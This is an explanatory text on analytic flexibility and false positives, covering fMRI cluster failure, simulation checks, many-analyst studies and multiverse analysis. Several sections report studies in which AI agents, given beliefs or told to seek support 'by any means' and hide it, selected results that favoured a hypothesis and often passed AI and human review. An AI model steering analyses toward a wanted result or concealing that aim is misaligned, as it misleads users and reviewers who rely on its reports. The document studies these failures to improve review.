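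The main cause was an assumption about how noise in one voxel relates to noise in another. The parametric methods assume that the correlation between two voxels at distance r is exp(−r²/2b²), where b sets the smoothness. In real scans the correlation starts to fall in much the same way but then has a long tail. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture fits better:

a × exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r/c)

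With b = 4 mm, c = 10 mm and a = 0.5, for example, the two formulas give similar correlations at a distance of 4 mm (0.61 and 0.64) but very different ones at 16 mm (0.0003 and 0.10). Noise therefore forms large clusters more often than the methods allow for. The looser cutoff of 0.01 produces larger clusters, so this problem affects it more. The methods also assume that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, and false clusters were most common where it was smoothest.

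These were methodological errors, but Eklund and colleagues also found an implementation error in 3dClustSim, an AFNI program that estimates cluster sizes by simulating noise. After smoothing the noise, the program rescaled it without properly allowing for the edges of the image, so the minimum cluster size came out too small. AFNI's developers fixed the 15-year-old bug in May 2015. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, compared the two versions and found that the bug had added at most 1 to 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate at the 0.001 cutoff and 3 to 5 points at 0.01. The rates at 0.01 were still far too high after the fix.

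### The replies and the corrected estimate

Cox and colleagues objected that the 70% figure was the worst result from over 3,000 simulations. It was also easy to misread. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that a 70% chance of at least one false positive doesn't mean that 70% of positives are false. If studies each find ten real clusters and have a 70% chance of adding one false one, about 6% of the clusters they report will be false.

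Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM. They wrote that the theory is an approximation that holds only for strict cutoffs, and that specialists already knew it failed for loose ones. They repeated some of the two-group analyses at a cutoff of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. This is a fair defense of the theory, but people using the software could still get too many false positives. FSL's default cutoff was 0.01, and about 65% of FSL studies in one review had used it.

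Other critics doubted that the scans were null data, because a resting brain is still active. Flandin and Friston argued that any fluctuation shared by everyone could happen to match the imaginary task. *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson, 2017) answered the general objection. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) assigned each person a different random sequence of two imaginary tasks, and the false-positive rates did not fall.

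But the critics were partly right about the single-group analyses. Even the permutation test had given too many false positives in these, and Eklund and colleagues traced many of them to signals near large veins. These signals appear in the same place in most people, so they cancel out when researchers compare two groups but not when they study one. After the team removed such signals and used two-sided tests, the permutation test had a false positive rate of about 5% at two sites. Getting the same result at the third site also required retraining the cleaning software on that site's scans.

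The original paper said that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* notes that many news stories took this to mean that a software flaw had invalidated them all. Nichols withdrew the 40,000 figure within weeks. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he estimated that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a cutoff of 0.01 or looser. Together these give about 3,600 papers, which he rounded to 3,500. Eklund and colleagues later estimated 2,500 out of 23,000. Both estimates count papers that used the unreliable setting, and many of those papers' findings may still be true. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests.

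Software changed faster than researchers' habits. AFNI added the long-tailed noise model and a permutation test, and Cox and colleagues reported that the permutation test's false-positive rates were all between 3.65% and 6.35%. But *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 53% of studies using clusters still had a cutoff looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from 61% in an earlier survey. People who develop methods did adopt the check. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* tested its new method the same way, and *Anatomically constrained volumetric smoothing enhances fMRI reliability* used task-free scans to count false positives from a new smoothing method.

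### When the simulation repeats the mistake

Before 2015, researchers had mostly validated fMRI methods on simulated data, which could explain why the problem survived for two decades. 3dClustSim, for example, simulated noise by blurring independent random numbers with a Gaussian filter. This noise has the short-range correlation that the parametric theory assumes, so a method based on that theory would have passed a test on it.

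The same thing can happen in the school study if the line `scores = school + pupil` becomes `scores = pupil`, which makes every simulated pupil independent. The ordinary t-test will give about 50 false positives in 1,000 runs and pass, although its real false-positive rate is 42%. An AI system that overlooked the schools when it planned the analysis will probably overlook them again when it writes the simulation. Its report will include a passed simulation test, which looks like much stronger evidence than a passed unit test.

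A reviewer can make this less likely by having someone who hasn't seen the analysis write the simulation from a description of how the researchers collected the data. Comparing the simulated data with the real data also helps. In this case, the correlation between pupils at the same school would be about 0 in the simulated data and 0.1 in the real data. But the reviewer has to think of calculating it, and a similar dependence between pupils who shared an examiner could go unnoticed if nobody recorded the examiners.

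Real null data avoid some of these problems but have others. Some of the resting scans weren't truly null because of the vein signals. The scans also made FLAME1 look better than it was. That tool estimates how much people differ in their response to a task, but nobody responds to an imaginary task, so there were no such differences to estimate. When Eklund and colleagues compared random groups of people who had done a real task, FLAME1 had about the same false-positive rate as FSL's simpler method. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans, and that the original study had used only the default size.

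### Whether every requirement can become a test

Simulations can expose methodological errors, such as an unpaired test run on paired data or an analysis that leaves out school. Anyone who can state a requirement can write code that checks it, and that code can then check every later analysis with almost no extra work. For any kind of analysis that agents run often, it is worth building a collection of these tests.

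But someone has to know the requirement first, because a simulation compares the analysis with a model of the world that the simulation's author has to supply. The fMRI researchers had the relevant theory for over twenty years, but they lacked a realistic source of noise to test it on until laboratories began sharing scans.

The author also has to choose the right quantity as the known answer. In the child-welfare example, a simulation could generate families with many warning signs, whose risk of another report is 40% if nobody investigates and 13% under the hotline's past decisions. A model that predicts 13% will pass if the author uses 13% as the known answer and fail if the author uses 40%. The simulation can't show which to use, because that depends on the choice of estimand.

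A simulation also can't show that its assumptions hold in a particular dataset. For example, it can't show whether the hotline's staff used only recorded features to choose which calls to investigate.

### Looking for failure first

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that researchers use agents first of all to look for ways a claim could fail. Serious attempts to refute a result used to take time that researchers would rather spend on the next paper. Agents can now produce both an analysis and attempts to refute it with very little effort, so there is less excuse for leaving those attempts out. Under their standard, a result from existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would have their own agents try to refute its main claim.

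To show how easily agents produce support for a claim, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported a result equivalent to scores 0.005 points higher for every 10 nmol/L (0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, p = 0.855).

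The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the first agent's units, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second agent's estimate was imprecise, so its large p-value is not evidence against the association. The demonstration still shows that an agent can produce whichever finding the user asks for.

That is a problem for the proposal too, because the second agent did roughly what someone carelessly trying to refute a claim would do. An agent told to refute a claim can keep trying analyses until one is not significant. Even if the agent runs every check honestly, a true claim will probably fail at least one of 20 independent checks at the 5% level by chance.

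Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues, as evidence that their standard is feasible. POPPER designs and runs a series of tests that try to falsify a hypothesis. To control errors across many tests, it converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, and multiplies the e-values as it goes. If each e-value still meets that condition given the earlier results, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 when there is no effect is at most 5%, however many tests it runs. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it only reanalyzes existing data, and they describe a case in which a significant genetic association in one type of blood cell could lead it to report evidence of regulation where there was none.

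For this reason, they want agents to design new experiments as well, and to treat claims without experimental confirmation as hypotheses. They haven't tested whether their standard reduces the number of false claims. An agent can also attempt only the refutations it thinks of, so one that has missed the grouping of pupils may test the result in every way except that one. The person responsible can partly address this by listing the checks in advance, stating what result would count as a failure for each, and including at least one check from somebody who knows how the data were collected.

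## How far results vary when several analyses are defensible

Many analyses of the same data can pass every check described so far, and some of them can give different results. An analysis path is a complete sequence of choices from raw data to reported result, and an analysis is defensible if competent reviewers find no major methodological error in it. If defensible paths lead to different answers, the reported answer depends partly on which path the analyst took, and readers usually see only that path.

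### Forking paths

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that a result can mislead even when the researcher chose the hypothesis in advance and didn't try many analyses in search of a result. People often picture the problem more narrowly, as a researcher who tries 20 analyses and reports the best one.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new school timetable affects exam results, and has scores in four subjects. The largest difference between the old and new timetables is in math. Math lessons have moved to the morning, when pupils concentrate best, so the researcher decides to look for an effect in math, runs one correct t-test and gets a p-value of 0.03. But if the largest difference had been in history, the researcher would probably have found an equally good reason to test history.

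If the timetable has no effect and the four subjects are independent, the chance that the largest difference is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The p-value of 0.03 would be correct only if the researcher would have tested math regardless of the data. The researcher did not cheat, and a complete log of the work would contain only one test.

Preregistration prevents this, but the other analyses remain just as defensible. Another researcher might have planned to test the average of all four subjects and reached a different conclusion. Many-analyst studies measure this variation by giving the same data and question to researchers who work separately.

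### How often human researchers agree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) is the broadest such study. It used a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, with one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalyzed the data behind each claim, and 457 people produced 504 reanalyses in total. Each analyst first used whatever analysis seemed best to decide whether the data supported the claim, then produced one estimate to compare with a specific result in the original paper.

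In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst who tested the claim agreed with the original conclusion. If five analysts each had a 74% chance of agreeing on every claim, all five would have agreed on only about 22 claims, so some claims must be much more robust than others. Results from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies.

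The reanalyses varied more in their estimates than in their conclusions. Only 34% of the estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% fell within 0.2. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original papers. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result.

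The study may make published research look more robust than it is. Aczel and colleagues left out papers whose data they couldn't get or whose results they knew had failed to reproduce, and the analysts could read the original paper, which may have influenced their choices. On the other hand, some of the disagreement may come from analysts' mistakes. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to make published effects less exaggerated but hardly reduce the variation between analysts.

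### Running the same prompt again

An AI agent's results can also vary when it repeats the same analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, to process a Canadian province's records of government appointments and fit a regression. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) ten times, for 480 attempts in all. The estimates differed between runs with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero.

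Cui and Alexander traced most of the variation to data preparation. For example, when records tied for order, the way the code sorted them determined which appointment counted as a person's first. Most runs still found no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. Some of this variation came from analyses that weren't defensible, since some models left out whole files.

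Results from repeated runs of one model can also vary too little. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated #fincap, an experiment in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. They obtained 158 sets of results from GPT-5.2. The table shows the estimated annual change and the spread of the estimates, measured as the width of the range containing the middle 80%.

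| Feature of the market | Median, humans | Median, AI | Spread, humans | Spread, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.1% | −0.2% | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realized spread (a trading cost) | 0.0% | −0.2% | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3% | −3.7% | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realized spread | 0.1% | −0.8% | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0% | 1.0% | 248.5 | 11.5 |

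The AI estimates were less spread out than the human teams' for five of the six hypotheses, because GPT-5.2 kept making the same choices. It usually estimated a trend by fitting a straight line to the raw values, whereas human teams often calculated average percentage changes. It also rarely removed outliers or left out the opening and closing periods of trading. Because of a confidentiality agreement, it had to write its code from a description of the data without seeing the trades. An agent that could see them might have treated outliers differently.

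Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors", but they don't claim that the human teams were right. Still, a user who ran GPT-5.2 ten times on clients' share of volume would probably have seen almost the same number every time, with no sign that human estimates varied much more.

Other agents are less narrow, at least in the number of analyses they run. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues used a question that 73 human teams had already analyzed, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Codex fitted 359 statistical models, about as many as a sample of 20 human teams, and Claude Code fitted 1,058. But 77% of Claude Code's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared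 with 59% of the human teams' estimates. Both agents also almost always planned to study a similar group of 17 to 22 rich countries, while the human teams varied their choice of countries much more.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

The same immigration data provide the clearest evidence that an analyst's beliefs can affect the result. In an earlier study of the human teams, researchers who favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while those who opposed it tended to find the reverse. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* tested whether AI agents would do the same. One group of Claude Code agents, running Sonnet 4.6, received a short paragraph saying that they strongly favored tougher immigration laws. Another group's paragraph said that they favored looser ones. Both groups were told to analyze the data rigorously, and neither was told to look for a particular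 result.

There were 20 agents for each belief. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. The agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between the human camps was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The average gap in z-scores, which measure statistical significance, was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

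The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which should have removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents' results still differed by 0.8 percentage points. Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. On the immigration question, the gap persisted when Codex with GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Code.

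According to the logs, the bias entered in two ways. The two groups' average results were nearly identical in the first round but moved apart as the agents saw their earlier results and decided what to try next. The researchers call this exploration. Each agent then tended to choose a final model that suited its belief better than its average model did, which they call selection.

Suppose the groups' averages are equal in round 1 and differ by 0.8 points in round 10, and their final choices differ by 2 points. The researchers would attribute 0.8 points of that final difference to exploration and the other 1.2 to selection. For someone checking an agent's log, comparing the reported result with everything else in the log can reveal selection. But exploration has already skewed the log itself, so the reported result may look typical of it.

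Two agents with opposing views on immigration responded differently to similar results while exploring the data. Both fitted simple regressions on the pooled data and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent opposed to immigration took this as consistent evidence. The agent in favor wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting the result and decided to add country fixed effects, which limit the comparison to changes within each country.

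Both responses are reasonable, and choosing between them can reverse a result. Suppose that in one country the immigrant share rises from 5% to 7% while support for welfare rises from 80% to 81%. In another, the share rises from 15% to 17% and support from 70% to 71%. In a pooled regression, each extra point of immigration goes with 0.94 points less support, but with country fixed effects it goes with 0.5 points more. That agent kept looking when the first result didn't suit its belief, although its choice may not have helped its case. In the real data, country fixed effects made a positive result slightly less likely on average.

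### Whether reviewers could see a problem

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reviewed all 160 final analyses before counting their results. An AI agent first repaired faults in how the analyses calculated uncertainty. Codex, running GPT-5.4, then judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of them (86%), and the gaps described above are for those that passed. Three people with PhD-level statistical training also judged each of 40 randomly selected analyses, without knowing that an AI had produced them. Of the 40, 31 (78%) got a pass from at least two of the three.

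These pass rates are less reassuring than they look, because the human reviewers hardly agreed on which analyses were sound. Their agreement averaged only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On average, each reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. By the formula for AC1, these two figures imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict roughly 60% of the time. Two people who each passed a random 69% of the analyses would agree 57% of the time. A panel of three such people would pass about 77% by majority vote, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

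The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. A reviewer that passed everything would have agreed on 31.

The researchers conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that review failed to expose the bias. Agents with opposing beliefs passed review at similar rates, but this would also happen if the verdicts were close to random. The reviewers saw only a structured summary of each analysis, without the code or the data, so they could not have caught a coding mistake or known that the agent had fitted 99 other models. They were also instructed not to fail an analysis for making a different reasonable choice.

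### Beliefs compared with instructions

Other experiments have found that beliefs alone have much less influence. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets: whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that match their ideology more closely.

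Each agent received one of five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth added that this was the agent's main goal, that it should achieve it by any means, and that it should not mention this in the report.

Agents given the fifth prompt supported the hypothesis more often than those given the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for programming. Most of that difference came from the instructions to search. Describing the hypothesis as true or false alone made a modest difference.

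Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the complete transcript of every run and passed 67% of the runs. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The audit therefore narrowed the differences between prompts, but nearly half of the runs prompted to search for support still passed. Access to the transcript probably helped, because the auditor could see the search as well as the final model.

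*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues, where explicit prompting could push Claude Code and Codex into inflating their estimates, but suggesting a direction had only a modest effect. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, suggests that knowing the expected answer can also bias an agent. Ten tasks in its reproduction benchmark were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, recognized this every time when it had only the study's files, but only 63% of the time when it could also read the published paper.

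In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues examined an agent's estimates separately from its final verdict. They compared three prompts: a neutral one, one stating a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and one instructing the agent to select the defensible results that best fitted that hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of runs whose verdict supported the hypothesis, and the average percentage of a run's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts.

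| Prompt | Claude Code: verdicts | Claude Code: estimates | Codex: verdicts | Codex: estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 18.7 | 15 | 23.4 |
| Stated belief | 25 | 18.6 | 20 | 26.5 |
| Told to select supporting results | 90 | 26.0 | 25 | 24.7 |

The instruction to select supporting results changed nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. It had little effect on Codex. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to rule out a substantial effect of belief. For Claude Code, the increase from 10% to 25% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to +38 percentage points.

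Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to plans with no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significantly negative. Judging by their counts, this explains only part of the change. Under the instruction to select, 12 of the 20 plans had no explicit rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from the 8 runs with one. With the neutral prompt, none of the runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. A reviewer would be safer fixing the rule in advance and applying it to the agent's estimates before reading its conclusion.

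The experiments with stated beliefs differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Study | Models | How the agent received the belief | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Stated at the start, with a reminder in each of ten rounds | Large |
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Stated at the start | Modest |
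| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Stated at the start | Too small to detect with 20 runs |

The ten rounds of searching most likely explain why the first study found a larger gap. Nobody told its agents to find a particular result, but they had to fit 100 varied models, recall their perspective before each round and then choose one model. Their beliefs made almost no difference in the first round, which is consistent with the other two studies. The first study also compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which would tend to give a smaller gap. The models and prompts differed too, so nobody can be sure which factor mattered most. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

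An ordinary user could easily recreate the riskier conditions. Someone who believes in a hypothesis, asks an agent to try another specification after each disappointing result, and picks the most convincing one follows much the same procedure. In the experiment, a run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### How much of the spread comes from a vague question

In the best-known many-analyst study, 29 human teams examined the soccer data. Twenty found a significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalyzed the study and challenged the usual interpretation of many-analyst studies. They argued that the question was too vague, so the teams were partly answering different questions. Aczel and colleagues also consider vague hypotheses a plausible cause of the variation they found, though they couldn't test this.

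Later experiments provide some support for the criticism. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration. Given the exact regression specification, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 93% and Codex 98%, compared with 69% and 78% without it.

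But a more precise question doesn't remove all the variation. In the Nature study by Aczel and colleagues, analysts had instructions for their estimates, such as which data or measure to use, and still only 34% of the estimates came close to the original. Bertran and colleagues specified the target quantity for all three of their datasets, yet defensible estimates for TV news ranged from negative to positive. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs about immigration also remained in the version of the experiment that fixed the exposure and the outcome.

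Some of these targets were less precise than they seem. Bertran and colleagues asked for an "adjusted" difference in red cards without saying what to adjust for. For TV news, they asked for a regression coefficient, whose meaning depends on the other variables in the model. The immigration target left open whether to compare different countries or the same country at different times.

The programming data are a better test because they come from a randomized trial and the target was the ratio of completion times with and without AI. Adjusting for other variables shouldn't change what that ratio means. Yet this dataset showed the largest difference between prompts, 66 percentage points, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Agents looking for support could still choose how to handle times of zero, which variables to adjust for, and how to calculate the standard error.

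When two agents disagree, a reviewer should therefore start by checking whether they estimated the same quantity. In the example with two countries, −0.94 and +0.5 are both correct. The first mainly describes how support differs between countries with more and fewer immigrants, and the second describes how it changes within a country as immigration rises. Choosing which one to report requires a clearer research question rather than more analysis.

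## Building and reading a multiverse analysis

Analysts who estimate the same quantity can still disagree about outliers, measures or models, often with no strong reason to prefer one option. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of these choices and reports all the results. It covers a list of combinations that someone has written down and justified, whereas the spread of results among AI analysts depends on which combinations they happened to choose.

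### The fertility study

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They used data from a 2013 paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius on the menstrual cycle, religion and politics. That paper reported that single women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious than other single women, and that women in relationships showed the opposite pattern. The p-value for this difference was 0.012 in a first study of 275 women and 0.004 in a second study of 502.

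Before testing anything, the researchers had to turn dates and survey answers into variables. Steegen et al. identified five choices in this step:

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to predict the start of the next period | 2 in the first study, 3 in the second |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths, and how to measure length | 3 |
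| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

Where possible, Steegen et al. took the options from other papers by the same research group, which makes it hard to call the alternatives unreasonable. The first study had 180 combinations, and they dropped 60 as inconsistent. For example, some combinations used the cycle length women reported to decide whom to exclude, but used a length calculated from dates to predict their next period. This left 120 combinations for the first study and, after the same step, 210 for the second.

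In the first study, only 7 of the 120 paths gave a significant result. If there were no effect, an average of 6 would be significant. In the second study, 88 of 210 paths (42%) were significant.

Much of the variation in the second study came from one badly worded survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The original paper counted these women as single. When Steegen et al. counted them as being in relationships, the effect on religiosity mostly disappeared. For attitudes on social issues, the effect was significant in nearly every path that counted them as single and in none that counted them as being in relationships.

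A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the number of paths to 40 and 70. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse and consider it the proper response to an unstable result. Preregistration doesn't deflate the multiverse, because it only picks one of the three definitions in advance.

### Forty-eight analyses of one course

Suppose an agent analyzes a trial that randomly assigned 400 people to take an exam course or not. As in the earlier example, the course adds 7 points to people's scores, 6 of them by leading people to study more. The first two steps are to list the choices and to give a reason for each set of options:

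| Choice | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | Keep everyone; drop scores over 3 standard deviations from the mean; drop those over 2.5 | Some people may have left the exam early |
| Outcome | First exam after the course; second exam | The two exams are equally hard and cover the same material |
| Control variables | None; last year's score; study time; both | Last year's score makes the estimate more precise, and study time differs between the groups |
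| Model | Ordinary regression; robust regression, which gives unusual scores less weight | Both suit roughly symmetric scores |

These make 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 paths. The third step is to drop combinations that don't work together. As Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, point out, options can be defensible separately but not jointly. They give the example of a strict outlier rule in a small sample combined with a complex mixed-effects model. All 48 combinations are workable here, so the agent runs them in a loop:

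```python
results = []
for path in itertools.product(OUTLIERS, OUTCOMES, CONTROLS, MODELS):
    if compatible(path):
        estimate, p = analyze(data, *path)
        results.append((estimate, p, path))
results.sort(key=lambda r: r[0])
```

It then plots the sorted estimates from left to right and marks under each one the options that produced it. Four of the 48 columns might look like this:

| | Lowest | 24th | 25th | Highest |
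|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit (points) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Outliers | Drop over 2.5 | Keep | Drop over 2.5 | Keep |
| Outcome | Second exam | First exam | Second exam | First exam |
| Controls | Both | Study time | Last year's score | None |
| Model | Ordinary | Robust | Ordinary | Robust |

The estimates jump from 1.3 to 5.9 between the 24th and 25th columns of the plot. Those columns differ in all four choices, so comparing only those two can't show what causes the jump. But all 24 paths below the jump control for study time, and none of the 24 above it do.

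The agent measures the effect of a choice by comparing paths that differ only in that choice. Controlling for study time lowers the estimate by 5.8 points. Switching to the second exam lowers it by 0.5, the strictest outlier rule by 0.4 and controlling for last year's score by 0.2, while robust regression raises it by 0.1. These differences are the same in every path because the example is simple. In real data, one choice can change the effect of another, as happened with the missing years and the country weighting in the debt study.

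### Removing options that change the question

If the standard error is 1.4 points in every path, an estimate has to exceed about 2.7 to be significant. Half of the paths pass, which seems to suggest that the evidence for the course is mixed. Separating the paths by what they estimate gives a different picture:

| Paths | Number | Median estimate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 3.6 points | 50% |
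| Without study time | 24 | 6.5 points | 100% |
| With study time | 24 | 0.7 points | 0% |

The paths that leave out study time estimate the whole benefit of the course, while those that include it estimate, at best, the benefit apart from extra study. The median of all 48 estimates measures neither benefit, and it falls in a range where there are no estimates.

If the written research question is how much the course changes people's scores, the analyst should remove the 24 paths with study time. The reason for removing them has to come from the written question, because somebody who looks at the plot first and then decides which paths to delete could make the share of significant results either 100% or 0%.

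The share of significant paths depends on how many versions of each option the analyst happens to list, so the 50% is not the probability that the course works. Suppose the researchers had also recorded study time in a diary and through a phone app. With three measures of study time instead of one, there would be eight sets of controls and 96 paths. If the new measures gave similar results, the share of significant paths would fall to 25%, although the course would be just as good.

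Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this mistake, which an earlier survey called the "illusion of probability", in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* They describe an alternative, which is to treat every result in the multiverse as possible, however few paths produce it. This makes sense only if every path is defensible, since one bad path can widen the range by any amount. Gelman helped introduce multiverse analysis, and he and his colleagues now consider it useful mainly for reflection and criticism and advise against taking it too seriously.

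### Testing the whole set by shuffling

The paths also share the same data, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If chance made the course group's scores too high, nearly all 48 estimates would be too high. To judge whether a set of results could be due to chance, an analyst needs to know what such sets look like when there is no effect.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) provide a test for this in *Specification curve analysis*, which also gave the sorted plot its name, the specification curve. An earlier version, *Specification Curve* (2015), applied the test to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. Four published critiques had each proposed a different analysis in which the effect disappeared.

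Simonsohn and colleagues listed alternatives for five choices, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and ran 1,728 analyses. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant. Changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made its result non-significant.

They then ran a permutation test on the whole set. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and counted the significant results among all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffles, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the p-value for the whole set is 425/500 = 0.85.

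The same paper reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly chosen names. Those with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks. The table compares the two studies on three summaries of the curve:

| Summary | Hurricanes | p | Résumés | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 more deaths | 0.459 | 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks | Below 0.002 |
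| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 | 90 of 90 | 0.125 |
| Predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 | 85 of 90 | Below 0.002 |

The middle row shows that agreement between paths can be misleading. All 90 résumé analyses pointed the same way, yet the p-value for this is 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so all 90 estimates must have had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The résumé finding is convincing because shuffled data almost never matched the size of its effects or its number of significant results.

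The test stays valid even if some of the analyses have standard errors that are too small, because those analyses will also produce too many significant results on the shuffled data. The shuffling has to copy how the treatment was assigned, as in the school study. When nothing was randomly assigned, Simonsohn and colleagues instead use bootstrapping, which resamples the data to simulate there being no effect. The test also doesn't show whether the analyses address the same question. Someone could run it on all 48 analyses of the course and get a small p-value without learning which benefit it referred to.

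### Equivalent, unequal and uncertain options

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that researchers too often treat analytic options as interchangeable when they are not. Suppose an analysis has five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Then only one of the 32 paths (3%) is right, and a summary of all 32 mostly describes bad analyses. They call this an analytic "black hole" because a huge multiverse can hide a real effect while looking thorough.

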